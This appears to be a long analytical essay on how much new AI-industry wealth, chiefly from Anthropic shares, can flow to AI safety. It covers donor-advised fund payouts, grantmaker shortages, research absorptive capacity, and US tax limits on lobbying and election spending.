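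The closest precedent for the founders' promise is the Giving Pledge, which Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates started in 2010. It asks billionaires to give away at least half of their wealth, while alive or in their wills. Like the founders' promise, it is public but not legally enforceable.

In *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank critical of billionaire philanthropy, found that only one living couple among the 57 American signatories from 2010, Laura and John Arnold, had given away enough to meet the pledge. Among 22 signatories who had died, eight had met it. The 32 original signatories who were still billionaires had become nearly four times as rich since 2010, before adjusting for inflation.

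These results are less damning than they sound. A living signatory who still has most of their money hasn't broken the pledge, because they can still fulfill it in their will. Some signatories gave away billions and got richer anyway because their shares kept rising. The sample is also small, so the 36% figure (8 of 22 people) shouldn't be treated as a measured probability for Anthropic's founders.

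The evidence on timing is stronger, and it is discouraging. Fifteen years after signing, hardly any of the original signatories had given away half of their wealth. The think tank estimated that they had given about $206 billion, but around 80% of it went to private foundations, and much of the money had not yet reached working charities. If AI safety needs the money within a few years, pledges that donors fulfil only in old age will help it very little.

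AI donors may give faster. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that few technology executives had ever managed to "empty the safe", but he expects the new donors to feel more urgency because they associate AI with both extreme danger and enormous promise. Adam Nash, who runs the DAF provider Daffy, also expects younger donors to give more quickly. Nash's company works with Anthropic's giving program and gains from such optimism, so Soskis's opinion should count for more. But it is still a prediction about people who mostly cannot sell their shares yet.

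DAF payout figures are more encouraging than the Giving Pledge's record. Suppose $66 billion of Anthropic shares entered DAFs in May 2027, the price stayed at $83, and the accounts paid out 25.3% of what was left each year (the 2024 average for all DAFs). About $43 billion, or 65%, would have reached charities by the end of 2030.

Dormant accounts would lower this figure, but only slightly. If they held 35% of the money, in line with the Michigan study, and the other accounts paid out enough to make the first year's average 25.3%, about 54% of the money would reach charities by the end of 2030. After that, payments would nearly stop, and about $23 billion would never leave the accounts. A high average payout rate in the early years is therefore weak evidence that the whole sum will eventually reach charities.

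Forecasters have been much more pessimistic. Manifold's *By the end of 2030, how much Anthropic money will have been* (2026) is a prediction market on how much money from Anthropic shares will have gone to charity by then. Before the listing, the odds were as follows:

| Donated by the end of 2030 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% |
| Less than $100M | 12% |
| $100M to $1B | 14% |
| $1B to $3B | 16% |
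| $3B to $10B | 23% |
| $10B to $30B | 16% |
| More than $30B | 13% |

The median is a little over $3 billion, less than a tenth of what the DAF average would suggest. The traders gave only a 13% chance to a total above $30 billion.

Part of the difference comes from the market's rules. Gifts to a DAF or a foundation sensibly don't count until the money reaches a working charity. But donations also don't count unless the market's creator can verify them, and many people give privately. One commenter guessed that the true total would be about $5 billion while the market would register only $500 million. Another warned against basing any decisions on the market, since only about a dozen people had traded in it.

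The forecast is also out of date. When the commenters discussed it, investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and some of the probability of small totals must have reflected the chance that the company wouldn't list in time. It has now listed at almost four times that value. Multiplying the old median by four gives about $13 billion. That probably overcorrects for the share price, because the traders would already have expected some growth, but it doesn't account for the listing having removed a major obstacle.

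Even $13 billion by the end of 2030 would be only about 5% of the $248 billion (at the listing price) that the fund, the employees, the match and the founders had set aside or pledged. The DAF calculation gives $36 billion to $43 billion from the employee program alone. The actual amount could easily fall between these figures. The DAF average is the less reliable guide for the first few years, because it describes accounts whose donors could already sell their investments and had mostly chosen charities before. Thousands of Anthropic employees will be making their first large gifts, and many will need advice on which AI safety projects are good.

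## How fast money can be turned into technical safety research

Choosing research projects well takes time, and few people do it professionally. The new donors will depend heavily on these grantmakers, whose disbursement capacity is how much money they can pay out in a given period while still evaluating projects well. Research groups have a separate limit, absorptive capacity, which is how much more money they can use well over the same period. When grantmakers are scarce, good researchers wait for money that donors are willing to give. Doubling a funder's grants may add very little research if there are too few researchers to use the money.

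### The steps between a fortune and a finding

80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide, describes how a funder's staff spend their time. (Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, and the guide's author used to work there.)

A grantmaker first has to find a project. It can publish a request for proposals, which can bring in as many as 500 ideas. It can also read new papers, go to conferences and ask promising people what they would do with a million dollars. If nobody is doing a particular piece of important work, the grantmaker can design an organization to do it and then look for a founder. This last method takes the most staff time per dollar, and it fails if no suitable founder wants the job.

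The grantmaker then judges the plan and the people, usually by talking to experts and to the applicants' former colleagues. In AI safety, this depends more on personal judgment than on cost-effectiveness calculations. If other funders have turned the project down, the grantmaker also has to work out whether they had a good reason.

Next, senior staff have to approve the grant, and sometimes the donor does too. Delay at this stage can prevent a project from happening. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who left a major AI lab to start an organization with seed money from Coefficient. Both had other job offers, and Brewer thinks they would probably have taken those instead if the decision had been slower.

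After receiving a grant, an organization still has to hire people, buy compute (the computing power for running and training AI models) and do the research. The limit at this stage is its absorptive capacity, or how quickly it can put new money to use. A funder can commit $100 million much faster than an organization can grow from twenty people to two hundred.

### Coefficient Giving's growth since 2024

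Coefficient Giving has published two series of figures that are easy to confuse.

| What the figures cover | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety team, November 2025 figures | $40M | Over $140M | No figure |
| Technical AI safety team, March 2026 figures | $46M | $157M | No figure |
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168M | $351M | Over $1B expected |

The first row comes from Mendel (2025), *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, a recruiting post by a member of the team. The second comes from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Both rows cover a single team that funds technical research, while the third also covers information security and the recruiting and training of new people. Comparing the team's $40 million in 2024 with the $1 billion expected in 2026 would therefore wrongly suggest 25-fold growth. On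 the broader measure, expected growth over those two years is about sixfold.

The team's growth in 2025 came largely from hiring: its headcount tripled, although it still had only three people investigating grants that November. According to the CEO's letter, better AI models had made safety experiments more practical, so the field now lacked funding and talent more than useful research ideas. The team published a detailed request for proposals, simplified its approval process for that program and made more than 200 grants. If the broader series includes all of the team's grants, the rest of the series grew by only about 60% that year.

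In 2026 the growth came from larger grants and faster decisions as well as new staff. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million across the broader portfolio in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It had shortened its investigations and cut steps that caused delay. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It also made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million during 2026.

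Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million to Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution uses mathematical theory and rigorous experiments to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The grant exceeds the total that Coefficient Giving's technical team gave in 2025. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, confirmation came only six weeks after the first conversation.

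*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, got $36 million in November 2025. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended giving it more than $70 million over two years. They also took just 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

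In the March letter, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. He expected some teams to concentrate on creating new organizations, which takes far more staff time per dollar at first. But by September the broader portfolio was on track to nearly triple. This is a reason to be cautious about predictions that a large funder will be unable to spend its money, even when the funder makes them.

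### How few people evaluate grants

In March 2026, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker guessed, after about 20 minutes' work, that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. Including program leaders and advisers would raise the number to between 70 and 90. If donors give $1.85 billion in 2026, as Manifund's figures suggest, each full-time evaluator will be responsible for an average of roughly $31 million to $62 million.

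Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new hire would probably move more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, he wrote, the money usually sits in an account for another year. At those rates, 10 to 33 new grantmakers could move an extra $1 billion a year.

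That is a small number of people, so it is surprising that the shortage has lasted. Mendel explains that his team wants people who could succeed as researchers, and most such people would rather do research. People who know the field well tend to be settled in their jobs, and some strong researchers lack other skills the work requires. When Coefficient Giving offered Mendel his job, it had no other candidates left. It has been reluctant to lower its hiring standard much because it fears lasting damage, though Mendel concedes that this reluctance may be a mistake. Pay is also a problem, since some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at an AI company.

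The blogger Scott Alexander, who sometimes evaluates grants for SFF, was skeptical. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, he named five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million. SFF's temporary evaluators work for a month or two and then move millions of dollars to groups like these. Alexander asked why, if that works, Coefficient Giving can't do the same.

Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good group might still need money. It might want to rely less on Coefficient Giving. Its extra projects might do some good but fall below the funding bar. It might have found a use for more money soon after its last grant, when Coefficient Giving's staff had no time to review it again. Or it might be waiting in the queue for a renewal.

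These reasons have different implications for other donors. A group in the queue lacks money because grantmakers can't disburse it fast enough, so a gift mainly lets the group start work sooner. A group that wants independence needs other donors almost by definition, however rich Coefficient Giving gets. But if the extra projects are below the funding bar, the shortage of grantmakers isn't why they lack money.

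Marcus Abramovitch raised a different doubt in the same discussion. Extrapolating from an earlier count, he estimated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety. With 50 grantmakers, that is 28 people each, many of whom work in companies or government and don't need grants. He would have expected a grantmaker to handle more. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that what mattered was how many people *could* work on AI safety with funding. Grantmakers spend much of their time finding such people.

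Abramovitch answered that if money is plentiful and opportunities are scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should do the research themselves. This is a fair point, because grantmakers, founders and senior researchers often come from the same small group. Hiring a researcher as a grantmaker increases how much money funders can give out, but slightly reduces how much the field can use. This is still worthwhile if the new grantmaker can fund dozens of researchers who would otherwise be doing something else, but not if those researchers would have found funding anyway.

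Regranting, in which a funder gives other people a budget to give away, could get around part of the hiring problem. A critic who commented on Mendel's post had suggested about ten possible grantmakers to Coefficient Giving, many of whom didn't want to leave research but would be interested in regranting. Resolution's grant includes a small regranting budget. Berger is less enthusiastic, arguing in his letter that moving grantmakers from a funder's payroll to a grantee's doesn't necessarily save much work.

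The shortage also affects small projects more than large ones. The technical team's 200 grants in 2025 averaged less than $800,000, and the team made about 67 grants for each of the three investigators it had in November. If those grants had been the size of the Long-Term Future Fund's average, $43,000, each investigator would have moved less than $3 million. At that size and pace, paying out $1 billion in a year would take more than 23,000 grants and about 350 investigators. A funder with a lot of money and few staff therefore has a strong reason to make big grants, even if some small ones would do more good per dollar.

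### Whether the grants stayed as good

A funder can easily give away more money if it lowers its standards. Mendel reported that the spread of impact per dollar stayed about the same as the technical team roughly tripled its grants, so the number of excellent grants grew about as fast as the number of mediocre ones.

This is better than the simple logarithmic model predicts, because that model assumes a fixed list of projects and the technical team was adding to the list. One of Mendel's colleagues said that without him, the team would have made fewer and less valuable grants in theory and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. A new specialist can help a team start making grants in an area where nobody has yet funded the best projects.

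Mendel gives an example of how a grantmaker can also make a project bigger. Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 of compute for an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try something more ambitious in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software does what it should. They founded a startup, Theorem, and said they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant. Theorem later raised money at one of the highest valuations in its startup class, but that valuation reflects what investors thought the company was worth, not how much the grant improved AI safety.

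The claim about impact per dollar deserves some skepticism because it is the team's own judgment, made in a job advertisement when many of the grants were less than a year old. It also covers 2025, when the staff grew about as fast as the money. In 2026 Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations while making much larger grants. In a June comment on Muehlhauser's post, Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker now at the Astralis Foundation, wrote that AI safety funders in general seemed to be accepting less rigorous investigations than a year earlier.

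Less rigorous grant investigations might be fine. A funder that has known Redwood for years doesn't need to study it from scratch, and a project may collapse while waiting for an answer. But some bad grants do harm beyond the wasted money. 80,000 Hours heard from grantmakers who regretted funding poor research that discredited a promising approach. A quick investigation is more likely to miss that danger, especially with a new organization that has no record to check.

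Good research is also hard to identify in this field. Dan Braun, an AI safety researcher, praised colleagues who had pursued ambitious ideas that didn't work out (Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*). One commenter replied that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer AI models, had probably been bad for the field overall because its researchers could have done something more useful. Mechanistic interpretability is one of the best-known areas of technical safety research. If experienced people disagree about whether it was worth doing at all, a funder can't easily show that this year's average grant is as good as last year's.

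The critic who suggested the ten grantmakers thought most of Coefficient Giving's staff lacked a good technical understanding of the hardest parts of alignment. On this view, funding could keep growing without reaching the most important research, because the people choosing the grants wouldn't recognize it. Mendel partly agrees that expertise is missing. He says that if Coefficient Giving isn't funding some kind of work, there is a good chance its staff haven't had time to think about it or can't tell the good proposals from the bad.

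Quality probably held up reasonably well in 2025, given that the team had added specialists and entered new areas. It is too early to tell for the much larger grants of 2026.

### What a research group can do with $100 million

If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, including salary, overheads and compute, $1 billion would pay for 2,000 people for one year, which is more than Abramovitch's estimate for the whole field, or 1,000 people for two years. His estimate may be low and the $500,000 is only illustrative, but the field can't absorb sums like this without bringing in new people, raising pay or spending more on compute.

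Higher pay is the easiest way to spend more, and it has mixed effects. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* encourages would-be founders to budget for salaries that can compete for top talent. Resolution pays well above what universities and nonprofits normally offer, though it won't match the shares that AI companies give their staff. Higher pay gains the field a researcher if it attracts someone who would otherwise have made AI more powerful, but if it goes to someone who would have done safety research anyway, the field is mostly paying more for the same work.

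Raising pay also affects groups that get none of the money. When a richer group offers researchers higher salaries, a small nonprofit with a fixed budget can hire fewer of them. One donor's large fortune can therefore reduce what another donor's dollar buys, even if the two never fund the same project.

New organizations may add less research than their budgets suggest when their staff were already working on AI safety. Irving was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Resolution's other founders came from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, an AI safety research group. They may get much more done with more money and compute, but their departures offset part of that gain unless AISI and Timaeus can both replace them. Berger told Smith that government AI institutes have already had a hard time keeping staff. Tsimerman's institute, by contrast, aims to attract mathematicians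 from outside the field.

Research groups can spend a lot of money on compute without hiring many people. Resolution plans to spend on graphics processors for small and medium-sized experiments, and on access to AI models that do part of the reasoning in its theoretical work. Frontier models can now make real progress on theory, so money can buy some research labor. This could considerably increase how much money the field can absorb, and a grantmaker can approve more compute for a trusted group much faster than they can vet a new one. But extra compute does little for a group that has run out of good experiments, and researchers still have to choose the right questions and decide whether an answer about today's models will apply to stronger ones.

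The supply of junior researchers has grown a lot, but it took years. In 2019, Coefficient Giving made its first grant, of $250,000, to the program that became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. The first cohort under its present format had five fellows. According to the CEO's letter, MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, admits 4–7% of applicants and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Those admission rates imply roughly 1,400 to 2,500 applicants for each cohort of 100. Plenty of people evidently want to enter the field, but many of those rejected may not be suited to research, and new researchers need experienced supervisors.

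Founders are harder to find. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a call for people to start AI safety organizations, backed by talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for referring a successful founder. Grants range from $200,000 to test an idea to more than $200 million for an exceptional team. An earlier post, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, advertised for recruiters to headhunt founders and offered $5,000 for a successful referral. Coefficient Giving wouldn't need to search this hard if it had enough good applications.

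Still, a request for proposals can draw more good applications than a funder expects. Coefficient Giving's first request for proposals to help people move into high-impact careers drew so many that it funded far more than planned, giving about $13 million to 28 organizations. Those grants weren't only for AI safety, and helping people change jobs is easier than leading a new research institute. But they suggest that an apparent shortage of projects can partly reflect how little a funder has looked for them.

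### Which unspent money can soon be spent

Coefficient Giving's record is good evidence that estimates of AI safety's neglectedness should count much of the money an experienced funder already controls. Coefficient Giving faced obstacles to spending quickly, but hiring a few people and removing some approvals made a large difference within two years.

The record is much weaker evidence of how fast other donors can spend. Coefficient Giving had made AI grants for a decade, knew hundreds of grantees and had a main donor who was eager to give faster. An Anthropic employee with $20 million in a donor-advised fund has none of these advantages. They can ask Coefficient Giving or another adviser for help, but they will compete for the time of the same few dozen evaluators. 80,000 Hours thinks that, for this reason, much of the new money might take years to spend.

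New donors can avoid some of the queue by giving to well-known groups, as Alexander suggests, so the unspent money is likely to reach groups like Redwood and MATS first. A donor who gives to them today is probably replacing some funding they would have received later. Judging an unknown researcher's application for $43,000 takes almost as much work as judging a far larger one. The money will therefore take much longer to reach that researcher, and the size of the fortunes is a poor reason to reject the application.

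Approval doesn't guarantee that money will turn into research, even for the largest grants. Of Resolution's $160 million, $108 million is firmly committed. The other $52 million depends on how well its hiring goes and how much compute it needs.

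## What limits spending on AI policy and advocacy

Almost any charitable money can lawfully pay for research like Resolution's. But US tax law limits who may pay for lobbying, such as campaigning for a law that would make AI companies test their models, and it restricts spending on elections even more. AI safety could therefore have more charitable money than it can use and still be short of money for politics.

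### Which money may pay for what

According to the IRS's *Lobbying activity of section 501(c)(3) private foundations*, a foundation is lobbying if it contacts legislators to support or oppose legislation, or urges the public to contact them. Legislation includes bills in Congress, state legislatures and local councils, as well as ballot initiatives. It doesn't include the regulations that government agencies write, so asking an agency for stricter testing rules isn't lobbying in this sense.

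The table shows roughly what each source of money may fund. An older IRS chart, *Common Tax Law Restrictions on Activities of Exempt Organizations*, compares some of the same groups.

| Source of money | Research on policy | Lobbying | Election work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Yes | Only indirectly, through general grants to charities | No |
| DAF | Yes | Only indirectly, through grants to charities | No |
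| 501(c)(3) public charity | Yes | Limited | No |
| 501(c)(4) group | Yes | Unlimited | Some, if it isn't the group's main activity |
| Political committee | Limited | Limited | Yes |
| Personal money | Yes | Yes | Yes, with caps on some gifts |

Private foundations have the least freedom to spend on policy and advocacy. They owe a tax on anything they spend on lobbying, and the IRS says the tax is so large that it generally acts as a ban. The IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* also lists spending to influence a particular election as taxable. According to Alliance for Justice's *Can a Private Foundation Make a Grant to a Non Public Charity* (2024), a foundation may give to a 501(c)(4) group for charitable work if it supervises how the group uses the money, but it may not pay for the group's lobbying.

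Foundations can still do a lot of policy work. An IRS letter says they may educate people about policy as long as they don't express a view on specific legislation to legislators, or combine such a view with a call to action when addressing the public. Some nonpartisan analysis is exempt from these limits. A foundation could pay for a study of how to test AI models for dangerous abilities and send it to every member of Congress, but it couldn't normally follow up by asking them to vote for a testing bill. The law therefore mostly restricts foundations once an idea has become a bill and somebody has to get it passed.

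Some foundation money does reach lobbyists. According to the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a foundation may give to a charity that lobbies if it doesn't earmark the grant for lobbying. In the IRS's example, a charity spends a small part of its effort on changing a state's mental health laws, and the foundation owes no tax even if the charity later uses the grant for that lobbying.

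Public charities also face a limit on their own lobbying, which grows more slowly than their budgets. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* describes a test that they can choose to follow. Under this test, a charity that spends $500,000 a year on its work may spend $100,000 of it, or 20%, on lobbying. One that spends $10 million may spend $650,000, or 6.5%. The limit stops rising at $1 million, when a charity's spending reaches $17 million. A charity that exceeds its limit owes a 25% tax on the excess, and it can lose its tax exemption if it lobbies too much over a four-year period.

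This limits how much lobbying large donations can fund. If AI donors gave ten charities $100 million each to spend in a year, the charities could spend at most $10 million of the $1 billion on lobbying under this test. Charities also can't campaign for or against political candidates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025).

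DAF donors can support the same charities, but they probably can't fund a lobbying group directly. The sponsoring organization owes a 20% tax if it makes a grant for a non-charitable purpose to a group that isn't a public charity. A rule that the Treasury proposed in the Federal Register (2023) would make clear that lobbying and campaigning count as non-charitable. It would also treat a planned chain of grants through intermediaries as a single grant, making it harder for a donor to pass the money through a friendly charity. Council on Foundations' *Taxes on Taxable Distributions from Donor Advised Funds under Section 4966* still listed the rule as a proposal in May 2026, but a cautious sponsor has good reason to follow it already.

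A 501(c)(4) group has much more freedom. According to the IRS, its main activity can be lobbying, and it may also support candidates as long as that isn't its main activity. But gifts to such groups generally aren't deductible, as the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations* explains. Suppose a deduction saves a rich donor 35 cents on the dollar. Giving $1 to a research charity then costs the donor 65 cents, while giving it to a lobbying group costs the full dollar. The lobbying group has to do about 54% more good per dollar it receives to be an equally good use of the donor's own money.

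Political committees can spend freely on elections, but some can accept only small gifts. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees can each give its new committee, AnthroPAC, at most $5,000 a year. If all of the roughly 5,300 employees gave the maximum, AnthroPAC would receive $26.5 million a year, or 0.04% of the value of the employees' share pledges and the company match. Super PACs can accept gifts of any size but must spend the money independently of the candidates they support.

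### How much of the unspent money this excludes

The main AI holdings described earlier total roughly $430 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion belongs to a charity, so none of it can pay for political campaigns and very little can pay for lobbying. Much of the $66 billion from Anthropic's employees and the company match will go through DAFs. The Public Benefit Fund's $70 billion could lawfully pay for lobbying, but Anthropic has ruled out lobbying and political giving.

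These holdings, the Future of Life Institute's money, and the part of Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune that was already in a foundation make up about 70% of the total, assuming all of the employee money goes through DAFs. Most of the remaining 30% is the Anthropic founders' pledge, which is the money least certain to arrive.

Donors make a commitment firm by giving the money to a charity or a donor-advised fund (DAF), and the same step rules out most political uses. A founder who still owns their shares can fund a super PAC, lock-up permitting, but can also spend the money on themselves. Anyone who discounts committed capital only for the risk that it won't arrive will therefore overestimate how much of it can pay for political work.

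Political gifts don't have to come from charitable money. Anthropic's founders hold $28 billion in shares that they haven't pledged, and 0.1% of that is $28 million, which would be a very large political gift by AI safety standards. Estimates of committed capital don't include this money because nobody has committed it, but the few people who hold it could change the field's political budget at any time.

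### Limits that donors and recipients choose

In January 2025, after recommending grants for SFF, Todd reported that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, high school outreach, the rationality community around the forum LessWrong, and "post-alignment" causes such as the possible sentience of AI systems. Losing this support mattered a great deal because Good Ventures then provided more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety.

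Todd guessed that groups in these categories could reach only about 25% of the available money, and that in SFF's latest round they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as other groups did. Under logarithmic returns, groups with access to a quarter of the money would face a bar four times as high. Todd's range implies an η of about 0.3 to 0.8 instead. These are one person's guesses, but they add a little evidence that returns diminish more slowly than the logarithmic model assumes. Todd still saw funding gaps even though SFF gave away more than $19 million in that round, well above its original target of $5 million to $15 million.

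At least some of the gap remained in October 2025, when Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* said that some conservative groups might do influential work on AI policy but may not be a good fit for Good Ventures. By September 2026, Coefficient Giving had hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. That should help it find and judge more policy grants, but it doesn't change what its main donors are willing to pay for.

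Some groups would rather not take the money. Todd knew of probably more than 20 think tanks outside the US that didn't want to seem influenced by an American organization. Coefficient Giving agrees that groups working on European policy benefit from recognizably European funders, and right-of-center groups from right-of-center funders. Most of the new AI money belongs to Americans who are current or former employees of a handful of companies in San Francisco. Even if that money grew tenfold, it wouldn't help a think tank in Brussels that can't take it without seeming influenced by Americans.

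Money from AI companies raises a further problem for groups that are supposed to hold those companies to account. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and that it has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI does accept money from large AI labs. Several other safety groups have no published policy on gifts from lab employees. These groups will have to decide quickly whether to accept such gifts, because the offers may arrive in the spring.

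The new donors may also prefer policies that their own companies would accept. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has argued for helping companies reduce risks without slowing them down. According to Transformer, groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, are unlikely to get much money from sales of Anthropic stock. That seems right, at least for now. Anthropic supports some regulation, including letting governments block dangerous models, but advocates who want the whole industry to stop will probably have to find other donors.

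Donors worry about their own reputations too. Gifts to candidates become public, and a foundation that also funds malaria charities may not want to be seen as taking sides. How much money this keeps out of politics is hard to know, because donors seldom disclose gifts they decided against.

### Whether outside money does two to five times as much good

In an October 2025 post, Coefficient Giving says it can typically point outside donors to grants that it believes are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. If this is right, the size of Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune should hardly deter donors who are free to fund political work.

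The post gives several reasons for the multiple but no calculation. They include the groups that Good Ventures won't fund and the policy groups that need a wider mix of donors. Another is that Coefficient Giving has blind spots. It was slow to notice that better AI models were making technical safety work more valuable, and it was glad that another fund had already been paying for some of that work. The last reason is that AI safety as a whole is underfunded, with climate philanthropy about 20 times as large. This is a reason to give to AI safety, but it doesn't support the multiple, because underfunding makes Good Ventures' dollars more valuable too.

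Matching explains part of the claim. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single donor, so a dollar from someone else can let them accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. It is tempting to say that the outside gift then counts double. But Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its dollar on something else. Suppose a policy group does v times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grant. The outside dollar adds v, and moving Good Ventures' dollar to the group adds v − 1, so:

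> good done by the outside dollar = 2v − 1

If the group is no better than the marginal grant, v is 1 and the match adds nothing. The outside dollar does twice as much good when v is 1.5, and five times as much when v is 3. Todd's guess about the funding bar is also two to five times, though this may well be a coincidence. Groups that Good Ventures refuses to fund don't get the match, so for them the multiple is v.

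A multiple of two is therefore quite believable for a well-chosen policy group. A multiple of five would require a group where money does three times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal grant and is also fully matched, and there can't be many. The claim covers AI safety in general, though policy groups are its clearest examples, and it describes the best funding gaps still open in late 2025. If new donors have been filling those gaps since, the multiple should have fallen.

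### The political money that has moved

Political spending has grown despite these limits. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a new 501(c)(4) group that campaigns for AI safeguards. It announced another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026).

Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that Anthropic had forbidden the use of the first gift for election ads. Many journalists had assumed the gift would pay for them. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.) Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law banning political contributions by government contractors. The July announcement says the restriction covers both gifts and applies to federal, state and local elections.

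The difference between education and electioneering can be small. One Public First Action ad said that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked people to call him about AI safeguards. Because the ad didn't tell anyone how to vote, it didn't necessarily count as political activity. But a group that can't openly support or oppose a candidate lacks one of the main ways to frighten politicians.

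The sums available for elections were smaller. By spring 2026, the three super PACs aligned with Public First Action had disclosed $3.48 million of spending. Public First Action's leader, Brad Carson, had said earlier that the group had raised nearly $50 million, but a spokesperson wouldn't say how much of that could go to elections. Anthropic's employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four candidates who favored AI safety rules.

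Leading the Future, a group of super PACs that supports candidates who want weaker regulation, had disclosed $50 million in donations and claimed to have raised $125 million. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A separate group led by a former Trump aide planned to spend $100 million, though as a 501(c)(4) it couldn't spend most of that on campaigns.

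Opponents' money is a problem for the usual idea of neglectedness, which counts only the resources that go *to* a problem. Malaria parasites don't raise funds. A simple model from economics treats politics as a contest in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If safety advocates spend s and their opponents spend o, then:

> chance of winning = s ÷ (s + o)
>
> value of one more dollar = o ÷ (s + o)²

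With $50 million against their opponents' $125 million, the advocates win 29% of the time. If they also had $125 million, they would win half the time, and their next dollar would be worth about half as much as it is at $50 million. But being badly outspent does not always mean that an extra dollar will have a large effect. If the advocates stayed at $50 million and their opponents raised another $100 million, the advocates' next dollar would be worth about 27% less, because a dollar makes less difference when total spending is higher.

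Real politics depends on much more than money, and Carson argues that his side needs less money because the public already agrees with him. If public support made each of the advocates' dollars count double, their chance in the first case would rise from 29% to 44%.

Public First Action also shows that political money can have an effect before anyone spends it. Transformer argues that the group looked like a serious counterweight to Leading the Future because people believed Anthropic was paying for campaigns and might pay for many more. That belief may have attracted other donors and made politicians less afraid to support regulation. Unspent money can't produce research, but it can influence politicians in this way, and a count of only the money paid out will miss that influence. The effect is fragile because it depends on people believing that the money could reach an election, and in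 this case most of them were wrong.

### Staff, trust and fixed dates

A donor with $50 million of their own, no legal obstacles and no worries about reputation could buy advertising almost immediately, but would need much longer to build a group that legislators listen to.

An AI policy group needs people who understand AI, know how a bill moves through a legislature and already know people on the relevant committees. Few people meet all three requirements. A training program can teach a graduate about AI in a few months, but it can't give them ten years of working relationships. As with researchers, hiring experienced lobbyists from an older safety group may add little to the field's capacity, because the older group loses them.

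Building trust also takes time, because a legislator's staff have to see that a group's facts are accurate and that it can keep information confidential. Funding can even make trust harder to build. Coefficient Giving says that money is less fungible in policy than in work such as delivering services, because each source of funding affects a group's position and influence differently.

Timing also limits spending. Most Anthropic shareholders can't sell many of their shares until the spring of 2027, months after the November 2026 midterms, and the next elections for Congress after that are in November 2028. A bill lapses if Congress hasn't passed it by the end of its two-year term, and the term that starts in January 2027 will be almost half over before the founders can sell most of their shares. They could still fund the next attempt at legislation, but by then other people may have written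 the main law, and changing a law is often harder than shaping it while it is being written.

### Technical and policy grants compared

| | Technical research | Policy and advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Foundations, DAFs and charities can all pay | The same donors can fund policy research, but lobbying mostly needs 501(c)(4) or personal money, and elections need political committees or personal money |
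| Speed | Coefficient Giving approved one $10M grant in 12 days | Ads can start quickly, but trust can take years |
| Size of grant | Up to $160M | Anthropic's two gifts were $20M each |
| Scarce input | Grantmakers, founders and senior researchers | Experienced political staff, and donors whose money a group can safely accept |
| Deadline | Before dangerous AI arrives, whenever that is | Votes and elections, often on known dates |

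A single neglectedness figure for research and political work combined can be badly wrong for one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that the field spends $1.5 billion on research and $100 million on lobbying and elections. Another $10 billion arrives, but because of the limits above, only $100 million of it goes to politics. Under logarithmic returns, an extra dollar for research is then worth 13% of what it was before, and an extra dollar for politics is worth 50%. An estimate based on total spending would put both at 14%, undervaluing political giving by a factor of more than three.

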